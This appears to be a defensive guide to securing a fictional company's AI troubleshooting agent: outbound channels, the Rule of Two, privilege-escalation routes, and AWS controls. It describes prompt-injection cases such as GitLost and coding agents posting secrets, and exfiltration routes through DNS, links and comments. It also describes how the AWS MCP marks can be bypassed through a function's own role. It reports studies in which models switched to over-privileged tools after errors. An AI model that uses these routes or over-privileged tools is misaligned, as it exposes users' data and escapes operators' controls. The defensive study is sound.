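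Suppose a customer registers with a username that contains a false explanation of a payment error and a harmful repair. The payment service rejects the name and logs it, but the reader sees "User#12" instead and reports the true error code. Suppose the company then adds a delivery note to the payment page without creating a template for it. Text planted in the note could reach the reader and make it report the wrong code. The text itself can't get past the reader, because the form has no space for a command or a web address, and an engineer can open the listed entries to see what really happened. The company should rerun the marker scan with every release, so that each new field gets a template before the agent reads it.

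## Judging outbound channels: how information leaves

Suppose planted text gets past the fictional company's defences, and the troubleshooting agent lists every role that can reach the customer database. An attacker outside the company benefits only if they can read the list or the agent can act on it for them. Closing outbound channels therefore limits the damage even from an injection nobody noticed.

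OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that a prompt injection attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. A prompt injection email that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked on ChatGPT in half of their tests. OpenAI therefore limits what a manipulated agent can do.

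### Finding the channels

An outbound channel is any route by which an agent's output or requests reach someone outside the environment. Some channels don't look like communication. Reading a web page, for example, tells the site's owner which address the agent requested. To find them all, a reviewer takes the list of tools and asks of each one:

1. What can the agent send when it uses the tool, including addresses, search terms and file names?
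2. Does the model choose where this goes, or does the tool's code?
3. Who can read it when it arrives, and which person or program receives it next?

The reviewer then asks the same questions about the agent's answers and any file, ticket or memory it writes, and traces where each copy ends up. The fictional agent's log tool sends nothing out, but the agent's answers appear in the company chat, where a trainee without access to the audit log can read them.

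*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends applying the same outbound controls to browsing, APIs, messaging, email, shell commands and add-on skills. It also finds that only some agents have even a basic list of permitted addresses.

### What a network allowlist stops

A network allowlist lets a machine contact only the destinations on the list. In AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), the agent's browser runs in a private network, and all its traffic passes through a firewall. The firewall reads the site name sent at the start of each connection, before encryption begins, and blocks and logs the connection if the name isn't listed. That log entry may be the first sign that someone is steering the agent. By default, the firewall can't read encrypted contents, and it relies on the site name being true, so AWS advises also filtering DNS lookups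 and adding rules based on IP addresses.

| Channel | What the allowlist stops | What it misses | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web requests | Requests to unlisted sites | Data sent to a listed site where strangers can read it | Fetching only addresses that are already public |
| Links and images in an answer | Nothing, if the user's browser makes the request | Data inside the address | Plain-text answers, with no images from outside |
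| Comments on public code | Nothing, if the code host is listed | Whatever the agent posts | No permission to post publicly |
| Messages and tickets | Unlisted mail and chat services | The wrong recipient on a listed service | Recipients fixed in the tool's code |
| Name lookups | Often nothing, because lookups take another route | Data inside the requested name | A separate allowlist for lookups |
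| Shared storage | Unlisted storage providers | An outsider's bucket at a listed provider | A rule that refuses buckets outside the company |
| Infrastructure changes | Nothing | Outsiders fetching data from their own machines | A rule that refuses outside access |

*Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in locked-down environments, uses a long allowlist of 205 domains, adapted from the defaults for Anthropic's Claude Code on the web. Coding agents download packages from many places, but a troubleshooting agent needs to reach far fewer. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) typically allows an agent only name lookups, an internal gateway to its tools, and the address of its model. If a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through an inspecting proxy and triggers a request for approval.

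Even a short list of allowed destinations can be too broad. *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives each type of agent in a healthcare company its own list, and the operations agents can contact only their model's provider, Slack and Telegram. This blocks arbitrary mail servers whatever instructions the agent receives, but allowing Telegram allows every account on it. An entry for all of AWS also allows public buckets and programs belonging to any AWS customer. AWS recommends using private connections to its own services and listing the specific outside domains the agent needs.

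### Links, messages and tickets

A web address can carry data, which the site's owner can read in the site's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that this can happen without a click, when a program loads an image or preview in the background. A list of trusted sites doesn't fully solve the problem, because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere.

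OpenAI checks the whole address instead. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web. The agent may fetch an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded it, since such an address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. Otherwise the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. This protects only against leaks through the address. The page may still contain hostile instructions, and too many warnings can train people to click through them.

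Many chat services fetch a linked page to display a preview, so an agent with private data could leak it just by posting a link in the chat (Willison, 2024). An application that posts to Slack can switch previews off for its own messages. Google closed a similar route when it removed clickable links from log summaries.

Tickets can seem internal when they aren't. Contractors or customers may be able to read them, and a ticketing system may email every new comment to a list of people. If the company adds a ticket tool to the fictional agent, the tool should write to a single project that only employees can open, and the model should not be able to choose who is notified.

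### Name lookups, storage and opened resources

Before a machine contacts a site, it looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). The lookup can reach a server run by the owner of the site's name, so it can carry data out even if no connection follows. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* warns that lookups through AWS's standard resolver don't pass through the network firewall, and recommends a DNS filter for them. In March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that an AgentCore sandbox still allowed DNS lookups even though its network access was described as disabled.

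AWS has since tightened that sandbox. Gebala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, found on 26 April that it no longer looked up outside domain names. An interpreter in a private network with no route to the internet still looked them up. After Gebala added a DNS filter that allowed only AWS names, all lookups of outside names failed in the same test. A company that moves an interpreter to a private network for safety therefore needs the filter as well.

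The tightened sandbox can still reach S3, as AWS now documents. The data that can leave this way depends on the role's permissions and on whose buckets the role can write to. A firewall rule that allows traffic to S3 allows it to an attacker's bucket as well as the company's. AWS gives an example policy for a private connection to S3 that blocks access to every bucket outside the company's organisation, its group of AWS accounts. The policy doesn't stop the agent from writing to company buckets that outsiders are already allowed to read. If the fictional company shares a folder of reports with its accountants, the agent should have no permission to write there.

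An infrastructure change can create a channel without sending anything. If a merged change makes a bucket public, an outsider can download its contents from their own machine without using the agent's network. The "Fix report delivery" proposal would have opened such a channel by letting a stranger's account take on the reporting role. AWS recommends both IAM Access Analyzer and organisation-wide policies that refuse outside access to the company's resources. The policies are the stronger protection, because Access Analyzer reports an opening only once it exists, but they would need a narrow exception for the accountants.

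### Safe steps that published secrets

A reviewer who judges each tool separately can miss a channel formed by two steps that are harmless on their own. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes findings from July 2026 by Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security. Meged tested coding agents in the build systems of three AI companies' own public repositories, using settings that the companies supply or recommend.

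In the pattern Meged describes, an agent reads a stranger's bug report, runs a few commands from it that were approved because they looked harmless, and posts the output on the public thread. Running a read-only command can be reasonable, and so can replying publicly on a public project, but in Anthropic's pipeline the combination published secrets. Anthropic fixed each flaw and paid a bounty, but Meged kept finding others. The last one needed no outbound connection to an attacker, so a network allowlist would not have stopped it.

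The other two companies' agents failed at similar points. Google's tool didn't enforce an operator's restriction when the command ran, and Google's advisory rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity score. In OpenAI's tool, a later stage of a build could trust files that an earlier stage had written. Novee builds AI agents for security testing and has an interest in such findings, but the bounties and Google's advisory support these.

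Meged advises companies to trace an agent's output, and anything else the agent can alter, through each later stage and check whether it is still safe to trust there. At the fictional company, a build job that reads proposals from strangers should hold no secrets. A separate program can then post one of a few fixed results, such as "tests passed".

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that removing one of three abilities from an agent prevents data theft. The three are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls some of the text it reads can make it fetch private data and send it out.

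Vendors usually fix such attacks by blocking the outbound channel in their own product. They can't do this for a customer who combines tools from several sources, which MCP makes easy. A single tool can also supply all three abilities, as GitHub's MCP server did in the attack that published private repositories. Willison is sceptical of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks and recommends not combining the three abilities at all.

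Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a new session, the agent needs supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it covers making changes as well as sending information out. An agent that reads a hostile web page and deletes a production database breaks Meta's rule even if no data leaves.

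Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the customer's details (A and B), so a person confirms every booking and the assistant can't visit web addresses it has made up. A research assistant browses freely (A and C) but has no private data beyond the user's request. A coding agent can change internal systems (B and C), so it reads only material whose authors the company has checked. Meta says its rule doesn't replace least privilege or protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that people may approve a warning without reading it.

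### Testing the fictional agent

The agent's four tools have these properties:

| Tool | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive data or systems | C: state change or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query IAM | No | Yes | No |
| Read logs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Propose infrastructure code | No | If the repository holds role policies | Yes |
| Fetch web pages | Yes | No | Yes |

An agent with all four tools in one session breaks the rule. Three of the six possible pairs also break it: web pages with IAM queries, web pages with logs, and logs with code proposals. Web pages with code proposals break it if the repository holds role policies. The other two pairs, IAM queries with logs and IAM queries with code proposals, don't break it.

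The combination of logs and code proposals matters most, because the agent's main job is to find faults and propose fixes. The company can keep both if an engineer approves each change before the trial plan runs. The repository should also be private, because anyone who can read it can read the proposals.

The agent should read web pages in a separate research session with no access to logs or IAM. Sensitive data could still enter that session through the engineer's question, for instance if they paste in an error message containing a customer's name.

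### Dividing work between agents

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, advised in September 2026 against letting any one component hold all three abilities. A company could follow that advice fully and still lose data if its agents exchange free text. In the Sentry attack, planted instructions passed between two agents this way, and private data can too.

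Two designs limit what passes from one agent to another. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and sends only bounded hints to a second agent, which performs the privileged actions. *L3M* (2026) is stricter. When an agent has to judge a bug report, a fixed program fetches the page and gives it to a fresh reader agent with no access to files or the network. The program asks the reader whether the report describes a certain kind of fault, and turns the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply, a failure or a timeout becomes "unclear". A page that takes over the reader can change only which of the three words the main agent receives. The wrong word could still send the main agent after a fault that doesn't exist, so a serious action needs a second check.

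Restricting an agent to fixed answers also limits how much private data it can leak. An answer chosen from three words carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A 40-character key made from 64 possible symbols holds 40 × 6 = 240 bits, so leaking it would take at least 152 such answers, whereas a single free-text reply could contain the whole key. A limit of ten questions per task would cap the leak at about 16 bits per task.

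### What the agent has already read

An agent still has the data it read after it loses permission to read it. If the company turns off the log tool halfway through a session and turns on web access, the agent can still send out a password it saw in a log. The session record that Parkinson and colleagues propose therefore covers all three properties, and any sub-agents inherit it. In their simulated example, a manipulated agent reads private repositories, loses access to them, and then asks to publish in a public one. The system refuses because the record still shows access to sensitive data.

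Meta lets an agent browse the internet and later gain access to internal systems in the same session, provided its ability to communicate is switched off first and stays off. This seems sound because a closed channel, unlike text the agent has read, has no further effect on the session, as long as nothing the agent started earlier is still running. Parkinson and colleagues' scheme would refuse this change, which keeps its check simpler.

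An engineer who already has an error code can let the agent look it up online before it opens the logs, but usually the agent has to read the logs first to find the code. Searching in a new session then helps only if the old session's context, memory and stored files don't carry over and the new session doesn't read the same private data again. The fictional company could have a program outside the model check the error code against a fixed list and pass only that code to a research session. The engineer would then read both sessions' answers and work out the fix.

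## Which permissions make the exposure worst

The fictional company can't apply every restriction at once, so it has to decide which of the agent's permissions to restrict first. An attacker could use them to learn who can reach what, gain lasting access, find out what the security team can see, and take data out. Most permissions help with one or two of these, and a few help with all four.

### Ten permissions and four exposures

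In the table, "High" means the permission is enough by itself to create the exposure. "Medium" means it provides part of what an attacker needs or works only under certain conditions. "Low" means it neither returns nor changes anything relevant. The ratings are judgements for an account like the fictional company's, with no approval step or automatic rule blocking the permission's use.

| Permission | Entitlement map | Persistence | Detection coverage | Exfiltration | Reason |
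|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List identities | Medium | Low | Low | Low | The list shows which roles exist but not the links between them. |
| Read policies | High | Low | Medium | Low | Policies contain the links, and some show which roles run the company's monitoring. |
| Change permissions | High | High | High | High | The agent could give itself or an outsider any access in the account. |
| Pass a role to a service | Up to high | Up to high | Up to high | Up to high | The service acts with the role's permissions, and the agent may control what it does. |
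| Merge infrastructure changes | High | High | High | High | The deployment role applies the change, and that role can change permissions. |
| Run code | Up to high | Up to high | Up to high | Up to high | The code can use the role attached to its machine and the machine's network connection. |
| Read application logs | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | A logged password may work long after the agent has gone, and logs hold customers' data but no way to send it out. |
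| Read alert rules | Low | Low | High | Low | The rules contain the conditions that trigger each alert. |
| Change logging | Low | Medium | High | Medium | The setting determines what investigators can see, missing records help a planted role survive, and a new setting could copy logs to an outsider. |
| Send outbound requests | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Requests can carry data out, but another permission has to supply the data. |

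Passing a role means assigning it to something that a cloud service runs, such as a new server or function. The identity that passes the role doesn't take it on, but may be able to control the server or function that has it. The exposure therefore depends on the strongest role the agent may pass. The exposure from running code likewise depends on the strongest role the code can use, but code on a machine with internet access can send out whatever the agent gives it, even without a role. Reading the audit log exposes almost as much as reading policies, because its entries show which permissions each identity uses.

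### What to withdraw first

Permission changes come first, because an agent that can make them can give itself every other permission in the table. Any permission that gives the agent access to an identity with this ability is equally dangerous and harder to spot. AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor policies that include its Permissions management access level. But its Write level includes passing a role and adding a user to a group, which gives the user the group's permissions. A reviewer who searched only for Permissions management would miss both.

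Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a public catalogue of such routes on AWS, sorted into five types:

- An identity changes its own permissions.
- An identity gains direct access to another one, for example by creating a key for it.
- An identity passes a powerful role to a new resource that runs code.
- An identity alters an existing resource that already has a role.
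- An identity reads a credential that someone left in a place it can open.

The catalogue had 65 routes when Datadog released it in December 2025. The open-source tools Datadog evaluated all missed 27 of them, so a clean result from one of these tools is weak evidence that an agent's role has no route to administrator rights. AWS recommends naming the roles an identity may pass, because a wildcard could let it pass any role in the account. The fictional company can deny its agent permission to pass roles, since troubleshooting doesn't require it.

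Merge rights and code execution come next. In the fictional account, merging is as powerful as changing permissions because the deployment role can change them. Datadog's catalogue includes a closely related route, in which an identity passes a role to CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, and deploys resources with it. Merging ranks lower only because the company can have an engineer and automatic rules check changes before the deployment role applies them, and can reduce that role's permissions. Running code is also easier to contain, since code without a role or a network connection can reach very little. If an agent can merge its own changes or run code under a powerful role, the company should treat that access as seriously as the ability to change permissions.

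*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) sorts 15 permissions for a model company into those that agents don't get by default, those they get with a justification, and those they normally get. It puts creating a pull request, the step before a merge, in the strictest group, although it classes this as a code permission. That default would take away half of the fictional agent's job. Requiring an engineer's approval before the trial plan runs is a reasonable alternative if engineers actually read the proposals.

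Read access combined with an outbound channel comes third. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a case that the security company Noma Security found and named GitLost. It involved GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let AI agents run automated jobs in a repository. The agent started when someone assigned an issue, read the issue's text and posted a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, so hidden instructions in a public issue could make it publish private data in its comment. SecurityWeek reports that even unauthenticated attackers could do this. If the agent had been able to read only the repository containing the issue, it would have had no private data to publish.

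This combination ranks third because the attacker gets only what the agent can read. With an agent that can change permissions, the attacker could read everything and leave a way back in. But although a company can delete a role the attacker planted, it can't recall a customer file once someone has published it. A hospital, for example, might reasonably close outbound channels before it deals with merge rights. Companies probably grant read access and messaging more readily than permission changes, so reviewers are likely to meet this combination more often.

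The permissions to change logging and read alert rules don't need to be ranked here, because the fictional agent can do its job without them and the company can remove both immediately.

### Why one rating per permission misleads

The fictional agent's permissions to read application logs and to send web requests are each rated Medium for exfiltration, but together they let an attacker take customers' data out. None of the agent's own permissions is rated High for exfiltration, so a reviewer who recorded the highest rating in each column would underestimate that risk. The permissions in AgentCore's default role combined in a similar way.

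*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives every tool a single risk level and proposes withholding risky tools, such as those that send, delete or pay, until the agent has the necessary authorisation. All read-only tools count as low risk and need no authorisation. This is sensible for a tool that looks up the weather, but the same rule would cover a tool that returns every policy in the account. A company could correct this by requiring authorisation for sensitive reads too.

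A single average across different risks can be just as misleading. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), the study that tested agents on 544 scenarios, divides them into five risks:

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Using a tool with elevated rights, such as administrator access | 139 |
| Bypassing a safety check or approval | 116 |
| Affecting more users, resources or systems than intended | 99 |
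| Accessing or exposing more data than necessary | 99 |
| Making a lasting change where a temporary one would do | 91 |

An agent that failed all 99 data scenarios and passed the other 445 would be a poor choice for reading customer records. Its overall failure rate would be only about 18%, while 6 of 11 agents failed more than 30% of the time. A company should ask for the results for each risk separately.

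How dangerous a permission is also depends on the rest of the account. Datadog Security Labs gives the example of the permission to replace a Lambda function's code. This permission achieves nothing in an account without functions, and it gives access to no other identity if none of the functions has a role. Something also has to start the function for the new code to run. The fictional company's backup program meets all these conditions because it has a role that can read the customer database and starts every night. The reporting role's leftover permission would matter much less if the backup program had no role. Reviewers should therefore recheck their ratings when engineers add a program, role or schedule, as well as when they change the agent.

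### A cost formula for a whole grant

The scheme by Parkinson and colleagues scores everything an agent holds together, so it can take combinations into account. An agent has a small baseline of permissions that cost nothing. It can request more, and pays for each minute it holds them out of a budget that refills over time. The formula is:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each *w* is the weight of a permission on one resource, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each *h* starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes repeated requests. In the paper's example, every earlier request, including a refused one, adds 0.25 to *h*, and that amount halves every 30 minutes.

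The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already holds. Here the forbidden combination is all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. A session with one property has φ = 1/3 and *s* = 1.5, and a session with two has φ = 2/3 and *s* = 3. The system refuses a request that would add the third, no matter how much budget remains.

The table shows scores for the fictional agent's grant and two reduced versions. The calculation assumes an empty baseline and a single set of simultaneous requests, so every *h* is 1. Each of the nine application logs counts as a separate resource.

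| Version | Sum of weights | Properties held | s | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole grant: IAM data, audit log, nine application logs, web pages, code proposals | 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 + 3 = 15 | All three | None | Refused |
| Read-only: IAM data, audit log, nine application logs | 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 | Untrusted input, sensitive data | 3 | 33 |
| Narrow repair: one application log with outsiders' text hidden, code proposals | 1 + 3 = 4 | Sensitive data, ability to change things | 3 | 12 |

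The read-only version costs almost three times as much as the version that can propose changes, because it reads far more. The narrow version stays within the rule only while the company hides every field through which planted text could reach the agent. If the company misses one, the session has all three properties and the system should refuse it.

Parkinson and colleagues chose these scores to show how the formula behaves, so the scores don't measure risk. The scheme is a proposal that they have not tested in trials. They describe the cost as a signal that makes some choices harder than others, and it does not estimate the chance of a break-in or the likely loss.

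The result also depends on how administrators divide up resources. If all nine application logs counted as one resource, the read-only version's cost would be 3 × 3 = 9 a minute, which is less than the repair version's 12. Parkinson and colleagues say that the absolute costs are arbitrary but the order need not be. Here, though, counting the logs differently reverses the order. A company that wants to compare grants this way should decide beforehand what counts as one resource, ideally treating each application's data as one.

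The weights should also reflect each tool's effective authority, not its name. If the narrow version's repository token could also merge changes, the agent could administer permissions through the deployment role. Code access should then weigh 9 instead of 3, and the cost should rise from 12 to 3 × (1 + 9) = 30 a minute. A scheme based only on the agent's own role would miss this. Parkinson and colleagues say the most demanding assumption behind their guarantees is that every route by which an agent can act has been found.

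A budget that permissions use up by the minute protects better against changes than against disclosure. An agent with no other permissions would use 1.5 units a minute, out of an example budget of 600, to read all IAM data, and it could download all of that data in one call. In the paper's simulated attack, the agent requests read access to one private repository a minute. Its usage rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth repository, and the budget runs out about 18 minutes into the attack. By then the agent has had access to each of the eight repositories for at least 11 minutes, which is plenty of time to copy them.

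Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limits exposure rather than harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend forbidding any permission whose misuse nobody can undo, or requiring approval each time the agent uses it. The same rule should cover the fictional agent's call that returns all IAM data.

The costs themselves may reveal which resources count as sensitive. The agent's model sees them so that it can choose cheaper tools and return permissions it no longer needs, and an attacker steering the agent could compare them. The paper suggests showing only broad cost bands, which would reveal less but also make it harder for the agent to choose well.

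### Read-only agents

In the LogJack study, Shah recommends limiting a debugging agent to reading logs and describing resources. Such an agent "cannot be exploited for privilege escalation or RCE regardless of injection". RCE (remote code execution) means running an attacker's program on the victim's machine.

Read-only access prevents an attacker from making changes through the agent, provided the access is read-only in practice. If the agent's tools can't change a policy or run a command, the model can't either, however persuasive the attacker's planted text is. But a tool that only reads may use a credential that can write, and an agent allowed to run only Terraform plans can still cause code to run.

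The claim doesn't cover what an attacker does with the agent's answers. Datadog's fifth type of escalation route is a read permission that happens to expose a credential. Its catalogue had no examples of this type at launch because the researcher wasn't sure they belonged there. The doubt is understandable, since a particular log may contain no credential. But if the fictional agent finds a database password in an error message and repeats it in the company chat, a trainee who shouldn't have access to the database can log in, even though the agent hasn't changed anything. Hiding sensitive fields and changing any password found in a log would prevent this.

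Shah's test results don't show how much such an agent would disclose. Shah describes them as an upper bound on the impact against agents with read-only tools, but the tests counted dangerous commands, not secrets in the agent's answers. Shah also suggests a policy engine that approves reads automatically, asks a person about writes, and blocks identity changes and shell commands. In the fictional account, this engine would approve a request for every role's policy without anyone seeing it. The company should add a separate category for sensitive reads.

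*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a small experiment that planted instructions in the tickets, logs and chat messages that network operations agents read. The agents had six simulated tools, including one that changed network settings and another that returned the network's internal layout. Three small models each faced 80 attack scenarios, for a total of 240 trials.

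| Defence | Unsafe actions, all 240 trials | Unsafe actions, 12 trials seeking sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 91.7% |
| Block on the tool that changes settings | 5% | 100% |
| Check on both changes and sensitive reads | 0% | 0% |

For the safety instructions, the overall figure covers 238 trials because two of the model's outputs were unusable.

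The block on changes cut unsafe actions from 82.5% to 5%. The remaining 5% were the 12 trials in which the attacker wanted the network's layout, and there the block made no difference. In another set of trials, the block also stopped all 30 legitimate changes, while the check, which compared each proposed change with a trusted approval record, allowed all of them.

Twelve trials from four scenarios are too few to estimate how often a real agent would disclose something. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best current models. The scenarios were artificial, and the check could work only if attackers couldn't alter the approval records. Shayoni and colleagues also classed fetching logs as a low-risk read, so the results don't cover secrets in logs. Still, the main finding doesn't depend on the models' strength, because a rule that blocks only changes doesn't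 stop a harmful read.

GitLost shows the same weakness outside a benchmark. Read access and permission to post a comment were enough for the agent to leak private data. It did not need permission to change code or settings. Posting comments looks harmless, so a company may allow it even for an agent it otherwise considers read-only.

Read-only access is still a large improvement for the fictional company. If the agent can't propose code, it can't plant a role, so only a stray credential could give an attacker lasting access through it. But it could still describe the whole entitlement map, which could help an attacker with write access elsewhere find a suitable role. Datadog's catalogue lists the permissions for finding such a role as useful rather than required, because the attacker may get the information from another compromised identity.

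An attacker might steal the reporting application's key without knowing what it gives access to, like the Sysdig intruder who tried roles with promising names. If the attacker can also question the agent, the agent could explain that the key leads to the customer database through the backup program. The attacker would then escalate using only the stolen key, with no change to the agent's permissions. An intermediary could withhold that explanation by refusing questions about roles unrelated to the requester's work, and removing the reporting role's leftover permission would make the explanation useless.

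## Restricting the grant

The fictional company now knows which of the agent's permissions to cut first, and it needs controls that enforce the cuts. The easiest would be a sentence in the agent's prompt telling it to use the least powerful tool that works. This helps, but measurements of how models choose tools show that the company can't rely on it.

### How models choose among tools

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested 11 models in 544 scenarios. Each agent had six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three had ordinary permissions and three had more than the task needed. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a failure whenever an agent used an over-privileged tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six models chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2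 and GLM-5 did best, with failure rates below 10%.

Errors caused most of GPT-5.2's failures. It chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. A troubleshooting agent works mostly on systems that are already returning errors, so it will often encounter the conditions that led GPT-5.2 to switch.

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce unnecessarily powerful choices. After such training, a small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of such choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at these choices worked better, cutting the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%.

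Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models in October. Some runs added an instruction to use minimum permissions and retry before switching to a stronger tool. Others added both that instruction and a label in each tool's description, giving its access type and a cost from 1 to 10. The table shows results for the five largest models.

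| Model | Used a powerful tool: no help | With instruction | With instruction and labels | Finished without a powerful tool: no help | With instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 67.3% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
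| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

These rates are higher than the original study's because they count every use of a powerful tool. The original measure does not count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. By that measure, the instruction and labels cut Qwen3.5-397B's failures from 38.4% to 2.9%, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped after three errors and reported the problem, which is safe but leaves the task undone.

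Irrelevant text also changed what the models did. When Parkinson and colleagues added response times to the tool descriptions instead of privilege labels, DeepSeek-v3.2's failures on the original measure rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. They conclude that labels can complement enforcement with little effort but can't replace it.

Neither study included an attacker, and AI companies have released stronger models since. But if the company running the agent removes the powerful tools and the permissions behind them, no model can use them. Flaws that vendors fixed in 2026, such as the one in AgentCore's package helper, let commands run without the model deciding to run them.

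### An identity and credentials for one task

The first control is a role that only the agent uses. AWS warns that developers often lend agents their own administrator roles, which are broad because a person is expected to use judgement. It suggests tagging every agent role so that a security team can list them all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that isn't in it. A separate role does not limit misuse of the permissions it contains.

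A role that covers the agent's whole job grants more access than any one task requires. On AWS, a program can limit that access by attaching a session policy when it assumes the role. The resulting credentials carry only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow, so a session policy can't add permissions. For example, if the role can read nine applications' logs and the session policy allows reading only the payment service's logs, the credentials give access only to those logs.

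The six agencies also want systems to check authorisation on every request. In their example, a company checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent still relies on that approval and opens sensitive account functions. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which a system issues only when the agent needs them.

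Session policies take engineering work, and a company can add them only where it controls the code of the agent or its tool server. With a ready-made coding assistant, the developer has to choose a narrow role beforehand. Session policies also fail if the agent's machine can take on the wide role itself, because an attacker running code there can do so without attaching one. At the fictional company, only a separate program should be able to take on the log role, and it should give the agent credentials that it has already narrowed.

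Limiting how long a session lasts protects less than limiting what it can do. The session in AWS's example lasts an hour, while the attacker in the Sysdig case needed eight minutes to gain administrator rights.

### Permission boundaries and organisation-wide denials

A permission boundary is a policy that limits the permissions a role can have. If an engineer later attaches administrator rights to the agent's role by mistake, the boundary still blocks everything outside it. A service control policy does the same for every identity in an account, and a resource control policy limits access to resources such as buckets, no matter who makes the request. These limits suit a central security team because they hold even when another team misconfigures its own roles.

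These controls can restrict more than the agent, though. If a developer lends an agent their own role, a boundary on that role restricts the developer too. An organisation-wide denial can stop legitimate work in many teams at once, so the company should try it in a test account first. AWS notes that service control policies affect only member accounts, not the management account that runs the organisation, so the fictional company would have to keep its applications in a member account for such a denial to work.

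A boundary on the agent's role does not limit the deployment role. The deployment role needs its own boundary, which should rule out creating users and turning off the audit log. Because the deployment role can change permissions, it might remove its own boundary, so an organisation-wide policy should deny that action.

### AWS's marks on agent requests

These limits can't distinguish a developer from an agent that uses the developer's role, but two condition keys that AWS introduced in 2026 can. A condition key is a fact about a request that a policy can test. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when a request came through any MCP server that AWS runs for its customers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains that server's name. AWS adds both keys, so a caller can't forge them.

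One of AWS's example rules denies the deletion of any stored file or bucket if the request came through an AWS-managed MCP server. A developer can still delete a file from the web console, but an agent using the same role through such a server can't. A company can also deny every request made through these servers across its whole organisation.

Some rules of this kind block more than intended. Another of AWS's examples is meant to allow requests to its container service through only one MCP server. It denies any request whose MCP server name differs from the permitted one. A request made without an MCP server has no such name, and IAM treats a missing name as different, so the rule also blocks engineers' direct requests. A second version, in AWS's guidance on agent access, avoids this by denying only requests that came through an MCP server with a different name.

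The marks cover only one path into the account. An agent that can run shell commands can call AWS directly, without a mark, as AWS warns. Companies that run their own MCP servers have to label each session themselves and trust that nobody has altered the server's code.

The mark also disappears when an agent starts a program that has its own role:

1. The agent asks an AWS-managed MCP server to start a cleanup function. This request carries the mark, but the rule forbids only deletion, so AWS allows it.
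2. The function runs under its own role and asks AWS to delete a file.
3. The deletion request carries the function's identity and no mark, so the rule doesn't apply and AWS deletes the file.

Pico's blog post *AWS marked the agent traffic*, which promotes a product that tracks agents' behaviour, describes this gap. AWS's documentation supports the point, since it defines the server-name key as present when an MCP service makes a request with the caller's credentials, and the function uses different ones. The documentation explicitly states that `aws:CalledVia`, an older key that tracks calls between services, is absent when a service acts under a service role.

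Pico recommends adding a matching denial, without the condition, to the function's role. That works for functions that never need to delete anything, but it would disable a cleanup function. The company can instead deny requests to start functions through an MCP server, except for functions that a reviewer has checked. This works because those requests still carry the mark.

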